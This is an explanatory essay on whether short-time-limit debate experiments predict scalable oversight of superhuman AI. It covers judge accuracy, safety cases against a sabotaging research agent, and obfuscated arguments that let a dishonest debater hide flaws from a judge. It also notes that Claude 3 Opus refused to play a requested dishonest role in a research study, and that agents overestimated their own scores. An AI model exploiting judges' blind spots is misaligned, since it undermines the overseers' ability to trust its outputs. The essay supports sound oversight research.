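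The curves agree at ratios of 3 and 12, so collecting more judgments there would not help. At 24 they predict 75% and 77%, and it would take about 3,600 judgments to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. At 96 they predict 69% and 76%, and about 300 judgments would be enough. A ratio of 96 means giving a judge five minutes to assess eight hours of work, which is expensive to prepare but feasible. Widening the range is therefore a far better use of money than repeating the short experiments with more people.

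Such an experiment would still rule out only one of these two curves. Accuracy might follow the floor up to 96 and then drop sharply once arguments become too long for anyone to keep track of.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a projection of this type, but instead of accuracy they use their score for the advantage of truth. They gave 100 mathematics problems to five AI agents of differing skill, with one small model as judge. They found that the advantage in debate was larger when the agents were more persuasive, but found no clear trend in consultancy. They think this suggests that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve, though they add that it doesn't formally guarantee this for superhuman systems. Many curves would fit results from only five agents, all well short of superhuman.

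### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher who knew how judging works at the large gap could choose between the curves, but she would hardly need the short experiments. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that people extrapolate because they can't study the target thoroughly, yet they seem to need the knowledge they lack to show that what they did study resembles the target in the right respects.

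Steel rejects the assumption that two cases are alike until someone finds a relevant difference, because it makes extrapolation easiest where people know least. Nobody can say in any detail how debates among vastly superhuman systems would differ from today's, but that is not evidence that they would be similar.

Steel proposes comparing the mechanisms at the few points where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not deliberately expose people to it, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process it to find out which animal was the better model for humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same type of mutation as the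 cells of exposed rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better model, without tracing the whole path to cancer in a living person.

The comparison works best at a bottleneck, a late stage through which any effect must pass. Khosrowi (2019) explains why in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. If a change at the start of the process still shows up at the bottleneck, differences further upstream haven't blocked it, so researchers don't need to examine them one by one.

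The judge's final decision, which is often about one small claim, is an obvious bottleneck in debate. Researchers could have debaters argue about work that took experts months and whose flaws were later discovered, then test whether judges decide the final claim as accurately as in short debates. They would also have to check that the final claim is false when the whole answer is false. In an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, the judge may correctly approve every claim he sees and still accept a false conclusion.

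Steel's method therefore partly solves the problem for work that takes experts months, because somebody can eventually establish what was right. It helps much less with reasoning beyond any human's ability, since nobody could tell whether the final claim was still connected to the truth.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reviews the result that Steel uses to justify his inferences, which applies when the different routes from cause to effect don't counteract each other. In debate they do, because an honest debater's arguments move the judge towards the right answer and a dishonest debater's move him away. A comparison would therefore have to show which influence is stronger at the large gap. Even where the result applies, it establishes only that a cause has some positive effect, not how large that effect is. It could support a claim that debate still helps, but not a prediction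 of 76%.

Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. The early chatbot experiments have this problem, because people who caught the assistant's mistakes and people who merely trusted it on unfamiliar questions could have earned the same scores.

Khosrowi adds that aflatoxin was an unusually favourable case. People had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed cancer, so researchers only needed to find out whether the poison was responsible. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. For instance, insecticide-treated bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing, and nobody can predict that from existing records of malaria cases. Predicting whether oversight of far more capable systems will work is a problem of this harder kind.

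Even so, researchers can test parts of the process in advance. In the malaria example, Khosrowi suggests trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use the nets. For oversight, researchers could similarly test people on single steps from very long arguments and ask experts where they would expect to be fooled.

Training presents a different problem because it changes the process under study. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers benefited at first. But the second crop required a quick harvest, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. An accurate account of the village before the project would have been a poor guide to the village afterwards. Similarly, an experiment may correctly describe how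 people respond to a model's arguments until developers use those responses to train the model. That training can reward the model for arguing differently.

Unlike toxicologists, developers can redesign the target to resemble the experiment. Before the United States auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, researchers tested several auction designs in laboratories, and the one the regulator adopted performed as expected. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, thinks that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing mechanisms. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which calls alignment engineering rather than science, says that if people judge well only with training, or only on certain types of question, developers can train them or give them only those questions.

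### What a safety case requires of its judges

*Against external validity* (Reiss, 2018) argues that asking whether a study's result carries over to a target encourages poor reasoning, and proposes starting from the target and assembling evidence about it instead. A safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, also starts from the target. It shows what someone would need to know about human judges before relying on them.

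*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers send the agent a question, leave it to work in an isolated data centre for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. The tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days. If a judge had five minutes for the whole paper, the time ratio would be between 480 and 1,440, assuming eight-hour days.

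The sketch doesn't require anyone to do this. Developers train the agent through debates in which the two sides narrow their disagreement to a small claim, and the judge decides only that claim. The judge would usually be a model that simulates human judgment. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that long reasoning reduces to short steps, rather than on the time ratio.

Buhl and colleagues identify a way the reduction could fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose an argument for a new safety technique uses "robust" to mean "passes the existing tests" in one step and "resists any attack" in another. Each step may be true under its own definition, but a judge who sees only one step can't notice the switch. The debate method the sketch uses as its example has no rule against such a switch.

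The developers would also have to show that human verdicts contain only limited systematic error, and that the simulated judge adds only a limited amount of its own. Buhl and colleagues are not worried about random errors, which should average out over training.

The overall accuracies from the short experiments don't show whether judges make random slips or all make the same mistakes. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time. If each judge has an independent 12% chance of a slip on every question, the majority of 25 judges will almost always be right, and a model trained on many verdicts will learn to tell the truth. If instead all the judges get the same 12 questions in every 100 wrong, adding judges makes no difference, and training will teach the model their mistakes. Experimenters would have to put each question to many judges and report the results question by question to find out which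 is happening.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence that systematic error is small. In mathematics and similar fields, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse in fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid familiar biases, but they would miss any bias that nobody has thought of.

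It is also unclear how small the error needs to be. The sketch allows for occasional bad actions by the agent, as long as one run contains too few to sabotage the research. In an invented example where the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 50 bad ones, an error rate of 1% gives 10 bad actions on average, well below the threshold, while a rate of 10% gives 100. A judge's score on reading questions can't be converted into such a rate, because the agent's errors also depend on how well training worked and on whether the agent seeks out cases that judges get wrong.

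Buhl and colleagues limit their case to an only slightly superhuman system and to research questions that involve no value judgments, where they expect people to be less biased. They still consider the argument weak with current techniques, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

Even good results from trial debates would go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for concentrating on justifying a system once developers have built it, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. By that standard, developers would have to repeat the trials as their models improved, because each trial covers only the capability gap at the time. In the sketch, developers partly allow for change by continuing to train the agent through debate after deployment.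 But that training relies on the same kind of verdicts, so it would not correct an error that the judges share.

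## Whether a shortage of time can stand in for a shortage of ability

The first premise of the extrapolation is that a judge who is short of time behaves like one who is short of ability. One way to test this is to ask whether more time would supply each thing a judge might lack. A time limit may imitate a shortage well if more time would fix it, but otherwise an experiment that limits capable people's time tests a different problem.

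### One question and four judges

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of two pilot studies at New York University, includes a question about a short computer program that starts with two numbers, 8 and 3. The program divides the first number by the second, writes down the remainder, and then subtracts the second number from the first. It repeats these steps, putting each new digit in front of the earlier ones, until the first number is zero or less. Judges had to say whether the result was 22 or 222.

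Dividing 8 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and subtracting 3 from 8 leaves 5. Dividing 5 by 3 also leaves a remainder of 2, and subtracting 3 leaves 2. Dividing 2 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 again, and subtracting 3 leaves −1, so the program stops with 222. An experienced programmer would be tempted to answer 22, because the code looks almost exactly like the usual way of converting a number to base 3, which divides where this program subtracts.

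Four judges might be unable to answer this question, each for a different reason. The first can program but has only five seconds. She sees what looks like the usual conversion and picks 22. She lacks only time, because with a minute to trace the steps she would have found the right answer.

The second judge can program and has all day, but he sees only the lines of code that debaters choose to quote. More time won't help him work out whether the program subtracts or divides unless it lets him see more of the code.

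In the hidden-text debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters would have revealed the whole story if they had gone on indefinitely, so the scoring discouraged judges from continuing. Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. An undecided judge who stopped at once scored −1, and a judge who was certain and right scored 0 before the deduction, so prolonging the debate more than 20 times was worse than stopping at once, even if it brought certainty. Since each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story, a sensible judge would always stop before seeing half of it. The researchers needed this deduction to keep judges from learning the whole story, but would not need it for judges who lacked the ability to understand the story.

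The third judge has the code in front of her but has never programmed, and doesn't know that the percent sign means "remainder". She could probably learn enough from a beginner's guide in an afternoon, but learning enough to judge a question in organic chemistry might take her years.

The fourth judge knows what every symbol means but lacks reasoning power. He can still trace the program for 8 and 3. But suppose the second number is −3 and the question is whether the program ever stops. Subtracting −3 adds 3, so the first number keeps rising, from 8 to 11 to 14 and so on, and the program runs forever. He could not learn this just by tracing steps, however long he continued, because as far as he could tell the program might stop at the next one. He has to notice that the number can only grow, and nobody can say how many extra minutes would make him notice. He might understand immediately if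 a debater pointed it out, which is the hope behind debate.

| What the judge lacks | Would more time supply it? | Where experimenters have created the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Yes | Reading tests with 90 seconds or five minutes per question |
| Information | Only if it brings more of the hidden material | Debates over a hidden text |
| Expertise | Often, but it may take years | Questions on law, medicine, science and code |
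| Reasoning power | Perhaps never | Mainly tests with weaker AI models as judges |

Kenton and colleagues tested both a shortage of information and a shortage of ability, and the results differed. They object that hiding a text limits the judge only "artificially", since very capable systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They used language models as judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In others, including mathematics and logic, judge and debaters saw the same material and differed only in ability. Compared with answering alone, debate consistently helped only the judges who couldn't see the article.

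The two kinds of task gave different results, which suggests that missing information is not a good substitute for missing ability. Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the judges' training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions directly rather than to assess debates. Human judges might therefore gain more from debate than these models did.

### Fast minds and better minds

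The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of superhuman mind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises two of them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, without necessarily being faster at anything else.

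A time limit is a good way to imitate the gap between a person and a machine that thinks like a person but faster. If the machine is a thousand times faster, five minutes of its work equal about 83 hours of a person's, or two working weeks. A judge with five minutes to check that work is in the same position as one with five minutes to check two weeks of a colleague's work. There is no such conversion for a machine that thinks better, because it would require multiplying the quality of a mind by a particular factor, and according to the guide it isn't obvious how to do that.

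One argument holds that the distinction between lacking time and lacking ability disappears if the judge is patient enough. Everything a computer does consists of simple operations that a person could carry out with pencil and paper. With unlimited time and good notes, a person could therefore reproduce any reasoning that an AI system can perform, so a better mind would only be a much faster one. Bostrom's chapter lends this some support by arguing that each kind of superintelligence can do different things directly, but that any of them could eventually create the others and so do the same things indirectly.

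In practice, the time required could be absurdly long. If a model performs a trillion simple operations to produce one word, a person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need about 32,000 years to produce that word.

Even a judge with enough time might not learn what he needs to know. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would arrive at its move without understanding why the move was good. He would have repeated the program's reasoning, including any mistakes, without judging it. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof is correct if every step follows the rules, whether or not the checker understands the overall idea. A judge who instead built a better mind to do the checking would face a similar problem, because he would have to decide whether to trust that mind.

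Bostrom explains quality partly by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably still not follow a proof in geometry. Those who think extra time can make up for less ability can answer that people have language and writing, which let them define new ideas, record intermediate results and build on the work of others. Schoolchildren now learn calculus, which took some of the best minds of the seventeenth century to invent. This is evidence that understanding an idea is easier than having it. But because people invented calculus, it doesn't show that people could follow ideas from a mind that differs from theirs as much as theirs differ from a chimpanzee's.

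The patient human therefore wins only if someone can break the argument into steps that a person can understand, and few enough to finish. He also has to get the steps right. If he makes an average of one error per thousand steps and doesn't check his work, he has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

### What hurrying does to reasoning

Time pressure could stop a judge from reasoning at all, so that he guesses or relies on first impressions, or it could leave him reasoning in the usual way but more carelessly. *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) reports an experiment designed to tell these apart.

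Participants learned about a machine with five coloured lights in a chain. Neighbouring lights either always matched (both on or both off) or were always opposite. Participants practised on neighbouring pairs until they got at least 15 out of 16 right in two successive rounds. They then answered 40 questions about all the pairs, including lights up to four steps apart. One group had five seconds per question and the other had no time limit. Each group had 81 people after exclusions. A diagram of the connections stayed on the screen, but participants could not take notes.

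If each step has the same chance *p* of an error, the chance of a correct answer after *n* steps is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ].

The formula takes this form because a light is either on or off, so a second error cancels the first. With a 5% error rate per step, a person would be right 95% of the time about a neighbouring light and 83% of the time about one four steps away. With a 20% error rate, the figures would be 80% and 56%.

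The time limit made people less accurate both on neighbouring lights, which they had practised, and on the others. Prystawski and Goodman had expected hurried people to remain good at neighbouring lights and drop towards guessing on the rest. The odds of a correct answer were 7.8 times as high without the limit in the main analysis, and 4.4 times as high in an analysis of only non-neighbouring lights. A 7.8-fold drop in odds would take someone who is normally right 95% of the time down to about 71%. Time pressure did not make the effect of distance steeper. People seemed to go through the same steps but make more errors at each one.

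The time limit shortened the median answer time by only one second, from 3.5 seconds to 2.5. The experimenters counted any answer that came after five seconds as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect lateness rather than poor reasoning. They also acknowledge that their simple task could not rule out the possibility that people reasoned carefully but stopped when time ran out.

In a second part of the study, small language models learned the same connections, and the researchers read each model's answers from an intermediate layer, which reduced the computation at every step. Answers from the fourth of eight layers resembled those of the hurried group, and answers from the sixth resembled those of the other group. This gives the premise some support, since less computation had much the same effect as less time.

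However, all these people and models had first learned how neighbouring lights were connected. Someone who hadn't would be right half the time, with or without a time limit. A five-second limit can therefore simulate a mind that takes the right steps unreliably, but not one that doesn't know which steps to take.

Voting or a second reading can correct the random errors that judges make when hurried, but not a mistake they all make because they lack the same concept. An experiment that relies on time limits may therefore make oversight look easier to repair than it would be at a large capability gap.

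Hurried judges can also make the same mistake when a wrong answer is tempting. The lights task had no tempting answer, but Prystawski and Goodman cite earlier studies in which time limits made people judge logical arguments more by whether the conclusion was believable and less by whether it followed. Nearly all programmers given five seconds might choose 22 in the example above. A debater on the wrong side tries to make the wrong answer tempting, so the lights results may understate how much hurrying affects debate judges. But a hurried programmer can correct the mistake with another minute, unlike someone who can't read the code.

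### How far half an hour of research goes

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much expertise a capable person can acquire while answering a question. It is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, so their research took them less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the experts' score.

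An hour with the story is enough to answer nearly any QuALITY question, but the GPQA participants needed knowledge that usually takes years to learn. If a doctorate takes four years at 2,000 hours a year, the study time is 16,000 times the participants' half-hour. That ratio is more than twice the one for judging three months of work in five minutes. It is an upper estimate, since a single question draws on only a small part of a degree.

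Expertise can therefore be thought of as time already spent learning. On this view, the non-experts in GPQA were short of time after all, and the premise holds in a weaker form. But it no longer supports the short experiments much. An educated reader given five minutes with a story loses less than an hour of reading time and keeps everything he has learned since childhood, so he is a poor stand-in for someone who would need several thousand hours to understand the question.

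The GPQA participants had no debaters to help them, and a good debater could sometimes supply the one missing concept in a minute. Their results also cover only one amount of time, so they don't show whether a day or a month would have closed the gap. The experts' score leaves room for doubt about the questions too, although it rises to 74% after excluding mistakes the experts later recognised.

### Why the coding pilots failed

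The New York University team wanted to create a large gap in expertise and test whether debate could overcome it. They hired five people who could not program but had already judged debates in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In each of two pilots, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies about what a program would output. The judges could see the code and use a search engine. GPT-4 Turbo argued in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about much harder programs in the second.

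| Pilot | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier programs, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Taken at face value, debate did worse than a single adviser who was wrong about half the time. With only ten sessions of each kind, the differences could easily be due to chance. In the first pilot, both debates that the team scored as wrong were about the program with 8 and 3.

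*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* takes the high scores in consultancy as a sign that the setting was invalid, so it does not treat this as a negative result for debate. The team wanted to imitate an AI system that could exploit a judge's ignorance. In a valid setting, advisers with the wrong answer would often have fooled the judges, but they almost never did. One appealed to the program's "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge took the vagueness as a sign of lying. Another claimed that 14 was less than 5. One judge worked out the answer himself.

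The team had trouble making the models lie well. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the truth. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest debater made more mistakes on them. The team tried giving the dishonest debater a false step-by-step record of the program's run, which made little difference. With these models, they couldn't find the questions they needed, which had to be hard for the judge, easy for the honest debater and possible to lie about convincingly.

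Expertise also proved hard to separate from information. Judges searched only about once or twice per session, and often poorly, for instance by entering a variable name that meant nothing outside that program. If judges have no outside facts, a skilled liar could invent a consistent but false version of the programming language. In the example, the liar could claim that the percent sign divides and rounds down, and a judge who had never programmed would need to look this up. A valid test of a gap in expertise therefore needs judges who can find independent facts, but not enough to answer the question without the debate.

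The high consultancy scores suggest a check for any experiment meant to create a large gap. If judges can usually tell when a lone adviser is wrong, the gap is too small or the adviser too weak. Carro and colleagues' recent experiment passes this check, since people who questioned a single adviser were right only about half the time. Models have also become better at defending false statements. But the researchers worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would converge on the same position, so they instructed each to keep its argument consistent with a broader claim about the topic. They concede that every existing experiment only approximates the gap it is meant to represent.

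### Rankings that change with the time allowed

The premise would still be useful if a short time limit preserved the order of the competitors. It didn't in RE-Bench, a benchmark METR released in 2024 that gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks under equal time budgets. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the systems when both had 32 hours. The two-hour results alone would therefore have given the wrong order for 32 hours.

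Those were 2024 models, but the pattern has reappeared with money in place of time. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. METR measured it using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for the models tested, which did not include the newest ones. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, but considers that figure very uncertain.

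The ranking among AI models can also change with the time limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, and reran six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time. The median limit was eight hours, which shrinks to less than four minutes at 1/128, so the experiment roughly spans the range from a short judging session to a working day. Every model did better with more time. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, but at the full limit Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% and Astra 44.2%.

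*AutoDataBench* (2026) found similar changes within a single model. Its agents write tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. When one agent had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the type of task it did best on changed. The extra time let it try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. This helped mainly by giving the agent information about the drafts' difficulty that it could not have worked out by thinking harder.

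More time helped agents much less in open-ended research. In *ResearchGym* (2026), their gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, and they spent more of the remaining time on retries and debugging. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on 15 research papers and found no evidence that longer runs produced better submissions, though slower agents may also have been weaker ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried six approaches and disproved them all within 14 hours. It never changed its approach again, though a person with the same difficulty might have thought of a seventh. Lack of time was clearly not the problem, since the agent had 110 hours left before its original deadline.

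All of these results concern doing work, and time may affect judging differently. OWE-Bench comes closest to testing judgment, because it also asked agents to predict how their own solutions would perform on unseen cases. They overestimated their scores by 21 points on average, despite having hours to test their work. Judging may still be subject to such reversals. For instance, a week of checking might help consultancy more than debate, because the judge could use the time to find the objections that an opposing debater would have raised.

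An experiment could test the premise by giving novices and experts the same questions, with five minutes, an hour or a week to answer, both with and without a debate. A time limit would be a reasonable substitute for missing expertise on questions of that kind if novices with a week did about as well as experts with five minutes, but not if the novices' accuracy levelled off well below the experts'. None of the judging experiments so far has varied both time and expertise like this. GPQA would be a natural place to start because its results already show how novices and experts compare after half an hour of research.

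## Whether long reasoning can be checked in short steps

A judge who lacks the time or ability to assess three months of work might still be able to assess a five-minute piece of it. If debaters could always narrow their dispute to one such piece, the size of the whole would hardly matter. The second premise of the extrapolation is that debaters can do this, and it has the strongest theoretical support of the four because computer scientists have proved versions of it. Their proofs assume that the debaters can find any error, that the question divides into small steps, and that the judge gets every step right.

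### What perfect debaters could show a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a computer program whose running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, the program can answer questions in a class called P. If an adviser gives it an answer to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can also handle the class NP, which contains questions whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find.

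With two perfect debaters, the same program can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with limited memory (again a fixed power of the question's length) and unlimited time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but nearly all computer scientists believe that it is and that a judge working alone could never finish some of its problems.

One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. With ten plausible moves at each of 100 turns, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible games. Two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing one game. If the first player can force a win, the debater arguing for that answer will win the game, and the judge only has to check 100 moves against the rules and count the score.

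The same approach works on questions unlike games. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many there are in each half of the range, and answers 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 upwards. The first figure is right, so Bob, her opponent, points to the second, which should be 73. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about ten halvings they reach a single number, perhaps 527, which Alice calls prime. The judge finds that 527 is 17 times 31, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to check that Alice's figures add up and test one number. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 halvings.

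Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since they don't expect any practical AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results give them hope that the models' skill, rather than the judge's limits, will determine which problems debate can handle.

### Checking one step in a million

Halving takes many exchanges, but cross-examination needs fewer because one debater writes out all the reasoning in advance. The idea goes back to research at OpenAI in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. They wanted to stop dishonest debaters from using an ambiguous term and deciding later what it meant.

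Suppose Alice claims to know the total of a company's million receipts, and she writes down a running total after each one. If her final figure is wrong, there must be a first wrong line, and Bob points to it. The total before it was 9,310.40, the next receipt was for 12.50, and Alice wrote 9,332.90 instead of 9,322.90. The judge checks only that one addition out of the million.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, a paper from February, calculated how much the judge has to read. They describe the reasoning as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take two bits (ones or zeros) and produce a third. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Each bit of the name halves the number of gates it could refer to, so the name has log₂(*S*) bits if the circuit has *S*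 gates. The judge then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes three more bits:

bits read ≤ log₂(*S*) + 3.

The judge reads 23 bits for 2²⁰ gates (about a million) and 43 bits for 2⁴⁰ gates (about a trillion). He therefore reads 20 more bits when the work grows a millionfold.

If three months of expert work (520 hours) divided neatly into five-minute steps, there would be 6,240 steps, and Bob could identify any one of them in 13 bits. The judge could then spend his five minutes on the disputed step, so the time ratio of 6,240 would not be an obstacle.

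But the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure how long a person needs to check them. Of the 23 bits, 20 only give the position of the disputed step, which a person could read in seconds. The other three are the step's contents, which in a circuit anyone can check against a simple rule. In ordinary reasoning, the step might be the claim that a factory's output fell because of a new supplier. A person could read that in a few seconds but need a week to find out whether it is true. The formula leaves out the time spent checking the claim, as well as any time the judge needs to learn what the words mean.

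Even the number of bits queried can be higher than it first appears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is close to the minimum they prove for questions whose answer depends on every bit. The maximum depends on the size of the circuit needed to check the debate, and if that size were the square of the question's length, their formula would give 43 queries.

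Sometimes the last step of a long argument can be checked quickly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined debate about a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value, and Alice traces through it to show that it doesn't. Bob then disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a library of existing code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

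Cross-examination also requires Alice to commit herself before Bob replies, and a small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that this can matter a lot. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With debate, this rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a digit at the start, but only to 74.4% if any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar. At least in this game, the liar evidently benefited a lot from being able to change its answer.

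### Errors that neither debater can find

In the receipts example, Bob can find the wrong line by doing the additions himself. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the error. Real debaters can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules but had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

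The standard example again involves primes. Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to pick a range that does contain one, then a narrower range within it, and so on. Nobody knows a fast way to find such factors (widely used encryption depends on this), so Bob eventually has to guess. If he guesses among ten ranges six times in a row, his chance of reaching a factor is one in a million.

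Yet both debaters can quickly establish that the number isn't prime. For any prime *p* above 2, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of this test work on numbers with hundreds of digits. Bob could win this debate by asking the judge to accept the test, but many arguments have no shortcut that a judge would understand.

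Changing who wins when Bob can't find the flaw doesn't solve the problem. If the rule gives Alice the win, she can defend falsehoods by making her arguments long and difficult. If it gives Bob the win, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one, by insisting there must be a flaw somewhere.

One response is to stop dividing the argument as the debate goes on. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time, but Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, she would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

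The full argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge can be impossibly long in a form a person can judge. If the conversion squared the length, a million steps would become a trillion. Cross-examination has the same problem, because Alice still has to write the whole trillion-step argument even though the judge reads only 43 bits of it.

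### Letting the doubter give odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different solution, prover–estimator debate. Buhl's safety case sketch is also based on this method. Alice, the prover, divides her conclusion into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then chooses one claim and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and the process continues until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Alice also earns points for predicting how Bob's estimates will contradict each other from one round to the next.

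Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 claims that all have to be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick a claim and is wrong 99 times out of 100. The newer rules let him say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true, so the conclusion is false by his estimate. If Alice bets that 99% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over 100 such bets, she would expect to gain 0.99 and lose 0.99, so she makes no profit from hiding an error that she can't find either.

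If all 100 claims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give exactly the same estimates. This time Alice knows that every claim is true, but betting on one of them earns her only 0.01 for exposing Bob's rejection of a correct argument. The debate therefore gives only a weak signal for telling her honest argument from the obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example above, ρ is 100, because 100 claims that each have a 1% chance of error can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

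Other arguments are much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those in favour. To reject this conclusion, Bob has to lower the estimates for the favourable studies by 25% on average, not just 1%, and Alice earns much more by betting against him. Here ρ is 4.

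If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, she will usually lose. The protection against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so the method errs by rejecting good work rather than accepting bad work. A developer could safely try it without knowing whether the arguments were stable, but it might reject most of them. Mathematical proofs are difficult for this method because a single false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

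This protection also holds only on average over many questions. Bob can still be fooled on some of them, although a model trained this way should learn to answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium. A good enough Bob provably exists, but the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so developers have to hope that ordinary training will produce him.

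He may also need a lot of computing power. The bound on this power includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of claims into which Alice divides each conclusion. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. In the drug example, which considers dozens of studies at once, the bound would be impractically large, though an easier strategy may exist for such a regular case.

The theory is recent, and an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that invalidated its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

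### Arguments that cost more to check

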